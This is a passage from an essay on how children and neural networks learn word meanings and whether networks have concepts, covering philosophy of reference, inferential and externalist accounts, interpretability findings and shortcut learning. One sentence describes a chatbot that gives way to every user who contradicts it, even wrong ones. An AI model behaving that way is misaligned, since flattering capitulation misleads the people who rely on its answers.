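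The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. If a child picks out three Dalmatians and asks each time whether the word applies, three answers of "yes" are not evidence against "dog", because the child chose the dogs. The formula also leaves out timing, which seems to matter. When John Spencer and colleagues (2011) showed adults the three examples one after another instead of together, the narrowing disappeared.

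The narrowest rule that fits the examples is sometimes wrong. The five samples of "red" in the earlier example were all red, round and shiny. If all eight types of object are equally common, "red" covers four of them and "red, round and shiny" covers one, so five samples favour the narrow rule by 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. A learner who still arrives at "red" must have thought the narrow rule very unlikely before seeing the samples.

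People learning from examples seem to prefer simple rules. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested how adults teach each other rules about objects that had three features with two values each: blue or pink, square or triangular, solid or hollow. In each of 208 pairs, a teacher who knew which objects were worth points either collected some while the learner watched or sent the learner written messages. Both methods worked well for rules about a single feature. For more complex rules, watching was less effective than reading, and learners who watched tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, a learner who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles and only triangles scored. This may be partly because teachers deliberately demonstrated a simplified rule.

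Classifiers learn from negative examples, such as pictures of other dogs, not to apply "Dalmatian" too broadly. They do not use the size principle, because the training error does not depend on how the photographs were chosen.

### Learning what kind of feature matters

"Red" is no simpler a meaning than "round", but a child who already knows "blue", "green" and "yellow" has another clue, because words used in this way have so far picked out colours. Goodman called such a generalisation about generalisations an overhypothesis. In his example, if each bag opened from a stack has held marbles of a single colour, then one marble from a new bag reveals the colour of the rest, even if that colour was not in any earlier bag. Likewise, a child who has noticed that things with the same name usually share a shape can extend a new name after one example.

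Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum turned this into a mathematical model in 2007. A number α describes how much the members of a category vary. When α is small, one shape dominates each category, though not the same shape in all of them. If there are ten shapes, all equally likely in advance, and the learner has seen one member of a new category, the probability that the next member has the same shape is

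(1 + α/10) / (1 + α).

For α = 0.005, this probability is 99.6 per cent. For α = 100, it is 10.9 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent for a learner who has seen no members. The model estimates α from categories it already knows while learning what each of them is like, so learning the first thirty nouns can make the thirty-first easier to learn.

Cacioli tested whether small language models learn this from text. The training sentences used invented words, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the three describing words stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Every blicket had the same shape but varied in colour and texture, and the other 31 nouns followed the same pattern. Cacioli trained transformers in three sizes, from 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters. Each size was trained on eight versions of the text, with five random starts per version, for a total of 120 runs.

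When the models chose between two shape words for a noun from their training, they were right every time. For new nouns, the models trained on the regular text scored between 51.0 and 51.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The second result alone proves little, because even an ideal learner would have scored 50 per cent. The models had seen no example of the new noun, and knowing that all zulls share a shape does not tell anyone which shape it is.

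In a smaller, fairer test, Cacioli first gave the models one example, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about zulls. On average, the right shape word moved up from rank 5.65 to rank 4.28. But it moved up almost as far, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the models had mostly become more likely to repeat a shape word that had just appeared.

Training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, and the models processed all of these nouns almost identically. That explains why they treated zulls and another new kind alike. It does not explain why the improvement was small, since a learner that had the overhypothesis should have put the right shape first for both nouns even if it confused them.

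Cacioli also trained models on text in which some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape. For these nouns, the models chose correctly 98 to 100 per cent of the time when they saw the usual sentence frame, but only 14 to 24 per cent of the time when they saw the noun alone. They had apparently learned which kind of word comes where in a sentence. Cacioli grants that the uniform training sentences may encourage this, and that models trained on more varied text might not fail. The models were also far smaller than those behind chatbots, so the experiment is better evidence about this kind of training than about language models in general.

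Some other networks have done better. Samuelson (2002) and Colunga and Smith (2005) built simpler networks that developed something like the shape bias from correlations between names and features. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small artificial languages in turn, and it acquired another bias found in children, a tendency to assume that a new word names something that does not already have a name. Training on many different languages pushes a network to learn what they have in common, which Cacioli's models did not need to do.

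### Whatever kind the sample belongs to

Teachers can point to samples of things whose nature they do not know, so they may not have in mind the rule that the learner has to find. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) considers someone who points to a glass of water and says "this liquid is called water". According to Putnam, the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, provided that the glass holds what speakers usually call "water" and not, say, gin. Chemists may take a long time to find out what counts as the same liquid.

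Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, whose seas contain a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. An English speaker in 1750 could not have told the two apart and might have called XYZ "water". Putnam argues that this would have been a mistake, because the word already referred to H₂O. Kripke gives a similar account of names for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger".

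If they are right, the world rules out some interpretations that neither teacher nor learner could. But the speaker of 1750 would apply the word incorrectly on Twin Earth, despite having learned it as well as anyone. The theory specifies which answer is correct, but not how learners usually find it.

Teaching a word by pointing to an example also faces the "qua problem", because any example belongs to many kinds at once. An echidna is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate, so we need to explain what makes a word introduced by pointing to one refer to echidnas and not to all mammals. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, discusses the common reply that the speaker has a description in mind, such as "that animal species". He objects that "animal species" must have got its meaning somehow, and if that took a further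 description, the problem returns. Children also learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle".

The description may also be false. Kripke was inclined to say that if cats turned out to be demons, they would not be animals, whereas the description "that animal species" implies that there would be no cats.

Reinikainen's own solution is that a word refers to the kind that explains the features that prompted someone to name it. A cat's genes and ancestry explain why it has whiskers and hunts. Being a mammal or a vertebrate does not explain all of these features, so "cat" refers to cats. This argument rules out "mammal" more convincingly than "feline". Reinikainen notes that a tiger cub has the same features without being a cat, which suggests that belonging to the cat family explains them about as well. He also limits the solution to observable natural kinds, so it does not help with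 "red" or "two". The size principle gives a learner some evidence, since three examples that are all echidnas, with no platypus, suggest a narrow meaning, but it does not explain what makes that meaning correct.

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he could rely on people who know the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. A language model has learned "elm" from text that such people wrote, so one could argue that its word refers to elms in the same way. However, Reinikainen describes adopting a word from other speakers as an intentional act, and it is unclear whether a language model does this.

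Even if it does, a learner can refer to a thing without being able to recognise it. The people who labelled the wolf photographs meant wolves by "wolf", but the classifier trained on their labels still relied on snow.

### What the speaker is looking at

Psychologists such as Paul Bloom and Michael Tomasello emphasise that children try to work out what a speaker means to talk about. In experiments in the early 1990s, Dare Baldwin had an adult wait until an infant was looking at one new toy, then look at a second new toy inside a bucket and name it. Infants about 18 months old took the word to name the toy in the bucket. A learner who only associated words with what was in view would have chosen the other toy.

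The philosopher Chad Engelland holds in his book *Ostension* that infants can see in people's movements what those people are engaged with, and can therefore learn words from conversations that nobody intended as lessons. According to Bowler's (2017) review, also titled *Ostension*, Engelland thinks that joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing together, is not enough to explain word learning.

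David Macarthur, reviewing Engelland's *Ostension* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, objects that knowing what someone is looking at still leaves pointing ambiguous, since a person who points to a pine tree may mean its wood or its colour. Engelland answers that humans share a nature that leads them to single out the same things. Macarthur doubts that this solves the problem, and the answer does seem to need something like Quine's inborn sense of similarity.

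To test how far a network can get without reading anyone's intentions, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera on a single child's head and transcripts of what adults said to the child. The network learned to give high scores to video frames and utterances that had occurred together, and low scores to mismatched pairs. Given a word and four frames from the recordings, it chose the right frame about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With photographs of single objects on a plain background, it was right about 35 per cent of the time.

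Vong and Lake, in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), repeated the work with three children aged 6 to 32 months and used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much training data. Networks learned some word meanings from each child's recordings.

These results show that a learner can pick up some words by association alone. But joint attention had already shaped the recordings. The child turned towards interesting things, and the adults often talked about what the child was looking at, so the network benefited from joint attention without being capable of it.

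*Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an object is named, it is often missing from the video frame or hard to pick out from the clutter. The paper's program first finds whole objects, follows them through the seconds around an utterance, and only then matches them with words. This builds in an assumption that many psychologists attribute to children, that a new word names a whole object.

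Another criticism is that Vong and colleagues' network went through the recordings many times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through each scene once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites Bowers (2025), who argues that this repetition invalidates any conclusion about how children learn. The paper describes a model that instead learns from a single pass in chronological order.

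### Training and correction

Engelland's son used "milk" for all liquids, including water and urine. Engelland thinks the boy was right to extend the word, because the adults had been talking about a liquid. Macarthur replies that a child who calls water "milk" does not yet know what "milk" means and needs someone to correct him.

Meredith Williams gives such correction a central role in her reading of Wittgenstein. To use a sample as a standard, a person must already be able to sort things into classes and see the sample as standing for one. A beginner cannot do this, but the adults can. They judge the child's attempts by their own use of the word and keep training the child until it counts the same things as the same. The community therefore has the place that the word needs before the child does.

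Michael Luntley objects that this reading relies on an empiricist model of learning, in which training has to supply what the pupil lacks. He thinks Wittgenstein's examples make more sense on a rationalist model, which credits the pupil with more mental activity, and that Wittgenstein's remarks on training are compatible with that model. He may be right that the pupil contributes more than Williams allows, but the builders' child in §6, who cannot yet ask for a name, does not seem to be reasoning much.

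In *Bring Me an Apple!*, Valeri (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that training is the foundation of learning but not the whole of it. The teacher in §208 shows the pupil what to do, lets him try, and encourages him or holds him back. This works only if the pupil responds suitably, and the same training can lead one person to bring the apple and another to eat it. Nobody can teach a dog to fetch if it always runs away from the stick, and it may be impossible to teach addition to a child who confidently insists that 2 + 2 is 7. Training therefore depends on a shared sense of what is similar and cannot replace it.

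Networks get far more correction than children do, and people's ratings of chatbots' answers are a little like the encouragement in §208. But correction affects only the mistakes that come up. A boy who calls water "milk" will eventually ask for milk when he wants water, and get milk. Training cannot correct a classifier for relying on snow if snow appears in all the wolf photographs and in no others.

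## What having a concept requires beyond passing a test

Whether the classifier that relied on snow has the concept of a wolf depends on what having a concept requires. Philosophers have given several answers, and they disagree about whether parrots, dogs, hospital patients and neural networks meet the requirements. How much a test score matters varies widely between these answers.

### Sorting things correctly

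On the least demanding view, people have the concept of red if they can reliably sort red things from other things. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) treats this sorting as one of two essential roles of a concept, the other being to enable people to perform tasks. A held-out test measures sorting directly. If sorting is enough, a paint classifier that names 99 per cent of new cards correctly has the concept, at least for cards under that lamp.

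Sorting things reliably is not enough for having a concept, because things without concepts can do it too. Iron rusts in damp air and not in dry air, but nobody credits it with the concept of dampness. Sorting also fails to distinguish concepts that apply to the same things. In an example of Quine's, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so someone who picked out all the creatures with hearts would also pick out all the creatures with kidneys, even though "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" mean different things.

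Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses image classifiers using this distinction between what a word covers and what it means. People label photographs using what they already know about cats, but the network receives only the labelled photographs, a small part of what "cat" covers. For Räz, having the meaning includes representing some of what follows from being a cat, such as being an animal and usually having four legs and fur.

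### Drawing conclusions

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom treat the conclusions a person draws using a concept as central to having it. Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person. But a person who says "That's red" is also committed to the thing being coloured and not green, and can give its redness as a reason for doing something, such as stopping the car. The parrot draws no conclusions from its remark, so in Brandom's view it does not have the concept.

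The reverse case is people blind from birth, who cannot sort paint cards by colour but know that blood is red, that scarlet is a kind of red and that nothing is red and green all over. On an inferential account, they have much of the concept of red, which seems right, and a similar case can be made for a language model that has learned only from text. Sellars, however, held that using a language also includes going from seeing a thing to naming it and from hearing a word to acting on it, which a written test does not cover.

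In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagines John, who sells ties and has always judged their colour by looking. After the shop installs electric light, John calls a tie green, and a friend takes it outside and shows him that it is blue. John knows that moving a tie outside does not change its colour, so he learns to say that the tie looks green in the shop but is blue. Sellars concludes that having the concept of green includes knowing in what conditions one can tell a colour by looking, and that this requires many other concepts. The paint classifier has only been shown cards under one lamp and could get full marks without any of that knowledge.

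Real parrots can do more than the one in Brandom's example. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes Irene Pepperberg's experiments with a parrot called Alex, who had to report whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, including objects and colours that had not appeared before. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels built a modest theory on these results. They propose that a creature has the concept of a colour only if it also has concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, and can combine these with the colours. Alex meets these conditions, although he never gave reasons.

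Newen and Bartels say how many other concepts are necessary. Brandom's account has more trouble saying how many correct inferences are necessary, because nobody draws all of them. A child who calls a whale a fish will probably infer that it breathes through gills. If one wrong inference meant that the child lacked the concept of a whale, the child and the teacher could not disagree about whales, because they would be thinking about different things.

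### Recombining what one can think

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which requires that someone who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every object *b* they can think about. So a person who can think that the apple is red and the box is green can also think that the apple is green and the box is red. Ten objects and ten properties give 100 thoughts of this form. A learner that could manage only the ten it had been taught would have ten separate responses, and there would be little reason to say that "red" meant the same thing wherever it appeared.

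Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense. It is debatable, for example, whether anyone can think that the number two is red. Animals are a harder case. Boge reports Elisabeth Camp's example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to combine representations of individuals with representations of what they are doing. Camp argues that recombination is not enough for concepts, because a creature must also be able to represent things it is not currently facing, as animals do when they find a new route to a distant place.

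A test is weak evidence of generality if its items repeat combinations from the training data. Combinations held back from training make a better test, provided the model has to act on them. Any program with some grammar can write "The box is red", so choosing the red box is better evidence that a model has the thought. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related observation, that minds with one such ability also have similar ones, to argue about the architecture a mind must have.

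### Mastering a technique

For Wittgenstein, understanding a word is closer to being able to do something than to being in a state of mind (§150), and understanding a language is mastering a technique (§199). Gilbert Ryle developed a similar view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that consulting a rule first cannot be what makes an action intelligent, because people can also consult rules stupidly and would then need another rule to consult them intelligently.

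Ryle's example of a marksman is close to the problem with test scores. A single bull's-eye may be luck. To find out whether it was skill, we look at the marksman's other shots, how he allows for the wind, and the advice he gives his neighbour. No single performance proves the skill, but Ryle thought a modest number of different ones was usually enough. Testing a model on a thousand paint cards from the same makers under the same lamp is more like watching a thousand shots from one spot on a still day. Success would rule out luck, but it would show little about how the model would do with different cards or lighting.

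Wittgenstein asks how far a pupil must continue a number series correctly before we may say he has mastered it, and answers that we cannot state a limit (§145), so the account has no pass mark. It also has difficulty with people who understand a skill they have lost, such as a retired skiing instructor who can no longer ski but still corrects pupils perfectly from a chair. One can reply that correcting pupils is part of the technique, but then the technique has to include much of what Brandom would call inference.

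### Relying on other speakers

Tyler Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a lot about it, including that it stiffens his joints and that it is better to have than liver cancer. When he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh, the doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with him.

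Burge holds that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, and therefore had the concept. To support this, Burge imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, the man's belief about his thigh would be true and would be about a different condition, solely because other people use the word differently.

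This account separates having a concept from understanding it fully. If the patient answers 49 of fifty questions about arthritis correctly, his score shows how well he understands the concept, but his having it depends on his standing in a community whose usage he accepts as a standard. Some misuse is too extreme for us to attribute the concept readily. Burge remarks that if someone applies "orangutan" to a fruit drink, we would hesitate to report that they think they have been drinking orangutans for breakfast.

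A language model may inherit the meaning of "arthritis", like that of "elm", from the people who wrote the text it learned from. But the patient defers to the doctor because he wants to use the word as doctors do. A chatbot that gives way to every user who contradicts it, including those who are wrong, does not hold its use of the word to that standard.

### How performance and competence mislead about each other

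All five accounts require something more general than a score. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms "competence" and "performance" in 1965. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is how well someone does on a given occasion. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because they panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that sceptics about language models mostly use the distinction to discount successes, but that it applies to failures too.

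Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a model can fail at something it is able to do. In one, the test demands an extra skill. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways to test whether models can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Asking models which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which sentence they assigned a higher probability. The question requires a model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from keeping track of grammar.

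A model may also be unable to do enough computation before it answers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one that can process a sentence repeatedly before answering. In one example, someone tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to choose what that was. After a few steps it gave "jars" a higher probability, and after more steps it settled on "glow sticks". Finally, one mechanism can interfere with another. Small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition kept making mistakes for a while because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

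Unequal conditions can distort comparisons between language models and people. In a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than the models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which place the same constraints on humans and machines. For example, an image classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot label a picture as meaningless static that looks faintly like a bagel. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people images designed to fool classifiers and made them choose between labels too. The participants picked the classifier's label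 more often than chance.

Critics may also compare models with an idealised human. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring nonhumans against an inflated conception of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a network while ignoring the mistakes people make.

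These are fair complaints, but if every failure had such an excuse, no test could count against a model. Hu and Frank's excuse is good because scores rose when they removed the extra demand and kept the grammar the same. A dispute about analogies is less clear. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool. Counting may well be a separate skill, but keeping track of an unfamiliar order could also be part of grasping "the next letter", and then the failure would be relevant to whether models have the concept.

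### Block's table

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone, however widely tested, cannot settle what a machine understands. He imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and store them all in a machine. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block holds that it has no intelligence of its own, because it only searches a list.

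Nobody could build this machine. Even if the person typing could choose from only 1,000 messages at each of ten turns, the table would need about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable, which is a sound reply when the target is a *definition* of intelligence in terms of behaviour. But counting the entries a table would need can help rule out lookup tables in actual networks. There are roughly 10⁷⁰ pairs of 35-digit numbers, so a model that adds them reliably cannot have stored all the answers. It must have some method, though the method may be a patchwork of partial rules.

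Wittgenstein wrote in §149 that if knowing the alphabet is a state of some apparatus in the mind or brain, there ought to be a second criterion for it besides what the person does, namely how the apparatus is built. Researchers have begun to apply this second criterion to neural networks, though we can rarely apply it to people.

### Looking for concepts inside the network

Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the network processes instances of the concept, and if removing or altering it changes what the network can do with the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a case that fits both conditions. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strong for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages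 and for photographs of it, but not for other bridges. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be seeing connections, and distinguish three levels of it. A network has conceptual understanding when it connects different appearances of one thing, as with the bridge. It understands the state of the world when it connects such concepts into facts and keeps them up to date. It has principled understanding when it replaces many separate facts with one procedure that generates them. Their best example of a principle is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 is 126 − 113 = 13. The network first memorised its training sums and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes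 through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did this. It represents each number *a* as a turn through *a*/113 of a circle, and adds two numbers by making one turn after the other. If the numbers add up to 126, the turns go once around the circle and end at 13, so the network gets the remainder without a separate calculation. It does this on several circles at different speeds and combines the results to identify the exact answer.

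Larger models rely less on a single mechanism. To add 36 and 59, a version of Claude combined an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit must be 5. Beckmann and Queloz call such a model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some shallow, which work in parallel and can override each other. Researchers found one mechanism that correctly handled the logical form of arguments, but models were still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Correct answers alone therefore do not show which mechanism produced them.

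Examining a network's internal activity also doesn't always tell us which concept we have found. Researchers usually identify a pattern of activity by the examples that trigger it, and Räz points out that this brings back Quine's problem. The network may have detected "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see an aeroplane. Altering the pattern can show that the network relies on it, but researchers still need a picture of such a tube that isn't an aeroplane, or of an aeroplane that doesn't look like one, to tell which of the two the pattern detects.

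### Concepts or proxies for concepts

Boge accepts that networks contain something that functions like a concept, but he prefers to call it a functional concept proxy. Such a proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in one set of tasks, but not in at least one task outside it. The definition is deliberately broad. When a referee asked whether an automatic door has a proxy for "person", Boge said that it presumably does, but that people built it in, whereas deep networks develop proxies by themselves.

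Boge has two reasons for not applying the word "concept" to neural networks. First, some concepts may depend on consciousness, as when someone pictures a triangle, varies its sides in imagination and sees what happens to the angles. Second, people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it with new ones. Students who begin a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", and a few years later they connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. Boge doubts that training a network to minimise one predefined error can produce such flexibility, though he expected the case for saying that models have concepts to improve as they learned from several kinds of input.

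The argument from a single error measure is weak because predicting the next word is a single objective, yet predicting text about diabetes, chess and tax law requires very different abilities. The definition of a proxy may also be too broad. Burge's patient uses "arthritis" correctly in nearly every situation and fails in one, so by the same reasoning he might have only a proxy. Still, the term is useful for asking in which tasks the substitute works and in which it fails.

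### Identical pictures, different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers gave the other the same layout and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the first network's picture.

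In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the skull come from the same parts of the network. Changing a single weight might widen the mouth or close one eye. In the trained copy, the two sides come from separate tangled patterns that become symmetrical only in the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internal representation "fractured", because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, in large models too.

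The two skull networks are a small, real counterpart to Block's thought experiment, because no test of their outputs could tell them apart. This also limits what they show about understanding the picture, since both draw it perfectly. The difference appears only when something changes the networks, so it matters a great deal for a model that people will keep training. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains in causal terms that two representations can match in everything we observe but differ in what happens when we intervene.

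The evidence from language models is thinner. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 every time. Counting should not depend on what is being counted, so the error suggests separate mechanisms for different kinds of things. GPT-4 did not make this error, but the researchers note that it might have unified the mechanisms or might only have more of them, and its correct answers fit both explanations.

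Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to train more orderly networks. They added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first for activity that was hard to compress. A network learning division modulo 97 then needed a median of 8,000 training steps to generalise, compared with 98,000 under the usual method. This suggests that orderly internal activity helps with learning. But in one setting, a compressor with fixed random weights also cut the number of steps to 33,000, so part of the benefit may come from restricting what the network can do.

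They also report mixed evidence from current models. These models represent the days of the week and colours in a regular way, but in a study by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well when the instructions were changed in ways that kept their meaning.

### Unfamiliar methods

Millière and Rathkopf judge a network's method by whether it is general and flexible. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to conclude that a network does not understand only because people do the task differently. Few people add by turning around a circle, but the network's method gives the right answer for every pair of numbers below 113, including pairs that were not in its training data. A table of memorised sums would fail their standard because it cannot answer a sum that is not in it.

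This reply works for any system that could exist. It doesn't work for Block's table, because he stipulates that the table already contains every conversation, so someone who denies that it understands must be objecting to the process itself. We don't need to settle that dispute to test actual models. The inside of a network is useful evidence because it helps to predict how the network will handle untried cases. An odd but general method gives better grounds for confidence than a familiar one that covers only some of those cases.

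### Five requirements

Testers can use the rival accounts of what it takes to have a concept together. Each account describes something we expect of a person who has learned a word well, and testers can check each expectation separately.

| Requirement | Example of a test for "red" | Account that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Name paint cards the learner has not seen | Reliable sorting |
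| The intended rule | Tell a dull red brick from a shiny green marble | Externalism |
| Agreement between definition and use | Say that burgundy is a dark red, and put a burgundy card with the reds | Inferential role |
| New combinations | Fetch a red slab after learning "red" and "slab" separately | The generality constraint |
| Changed contexts | Call orange-brown hair "red" but return a tin of "red" paint in that colour | Mastery of a technique |

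Externalism supports the requirement that a learner follow the intended rule, because it places the standard outside the learner. If "red" meant whatever rule the classifier had picked up, the classifier could never be wrong. Brandom's parrot might meet only the first two requirements. A model can define a word perfectly and then misapply it, a pattern researchers call potemkin understanding. The last requirement is the most open-ended, particularly if Charles Travis is right that what a word contributes to a true statement varies with the occasion.

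We can say that a learner that meets all five requirements has a robust grasp of the concept. This is a working standard for understanding, and someone can fall short of it and still have the concept in Burge's sense, as his patient does. Grasp can also be partial. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one of them is negative. The child has partly learned addition, and a teacher who wants to help needs to know where the child goes wrong more than whether to say that the child "has" the concept. People also miss combinations and misjudge contexts, so a model's result on each requirement is most informative when compared with a human result on the same test.

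## How trained networks generalise outside their training data

A high score on new items similar to the training data does not show which rule a network has learned. Researchers have also tested image classifiers, language models and a network that predicts planetary orbits on items that differ systematically from the training data. They disagree about whether more training data is enough to make networks generalise to such items.

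### Definitions and distinctions

Stuart Armstrong describes the problem in terms of sets. Let Ω be the set of all possible objects, and let the environment E be the part of Ω that a learner expects to meet. A teacher points to some examples S in E, and the learner extends them to a natural category within E, called S(E). If S contains the dogs a child has seen and E is the child's world, S(E) contains all the dogs in that world. The distinction for this category is a function that equals 1 on S(E) and 0 on the rest of E. It is undefined outside E.

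Only one function separates the dogs in E from everything else in E, but several procedures may compute it. Suppose that every dog in E is small and black, and that nothing else in E is both. "Is it a dog?" and "Is it small and black?" have the same answer for every object in E. A larger set, E′, also contains white poodles, Saint Bernards and black rocks. Armstrong expects a person who learned from the examples in E to count the poodles and Saint Bernards as dogs and to leave out the rocks. A program that checks for small black things will accept the rocks and reject the poodles, although it made no mistakes in E. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically go wrong in this way.

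He also gives the example of Plato, who supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped. The definition worked for the creatures an Athenian was likely to meet, until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" rather than conclude that the chicken was human, so he must have been relying on something other than his definition.

Armstrong also argues that the order in which a learner meets new environments can change the result. Suppose E₀ contains only small black dogs, E₁ adds wolves and Saint Bernards, and E₂ contains all kinds of dogs and other animals.

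| Environments the learner meets | What the learner ends up calling "dogs" |
|---|---|
| E₀, then E₂ | dogs |
| E₀, then E₁ (wolves admitted), then E₂ | dogs and wolves |
| E₀, then E₁ (Saint Bernards excluded), then E₂ | small dogs |

In E₁ the learner has to draw a boundary with little evidence, because wolves and Saint Bernards both differ from small black dogs. The next step builds on that decision. A learner who counted wolves as dogs now uses them as examples, and extends the word to whatever resembles either wolves or dogs. A learner who goes straight from E₀ to E₂ sees the whole range of dogs at once and never has to make that early decision.

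This result depends on the learner trusting its earlier guesses as much as the teacher's examples. A child who learned more about wolves would probably take them out of the category, but a model retrained on its own labels might not.

The weak point in Armstrong's account is the idea of a "natural" extension. He assumes that a set of examples has one in each environment, while admitting that there could be many candidates. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, so his contrast describes the failure well but doesn't explain how people avoid it.

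### Shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers call a rule of this kind a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training examples but fail on new items from the same distribution, which is called overfitting. A shortcut works on new items from the same distribution but fails on items from a different one, while the intended rule works on both.

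Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between object and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use the object's position instead of its shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People usually go by shape, but nothing in those pictures favoured shape over position. The result also depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have relied on position in this way.

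*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025) describes the best-known example, a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies and that relied on snow to do it. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the training photographs to produce this fault, so that they could test whether people would notice it once a program explained the model's answers. The case shows that a classifier can learn such a rule, but not how often this happens by accident.

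Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that is better evidence of accidental success. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so the detector could make reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

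### A bird on the wrong background

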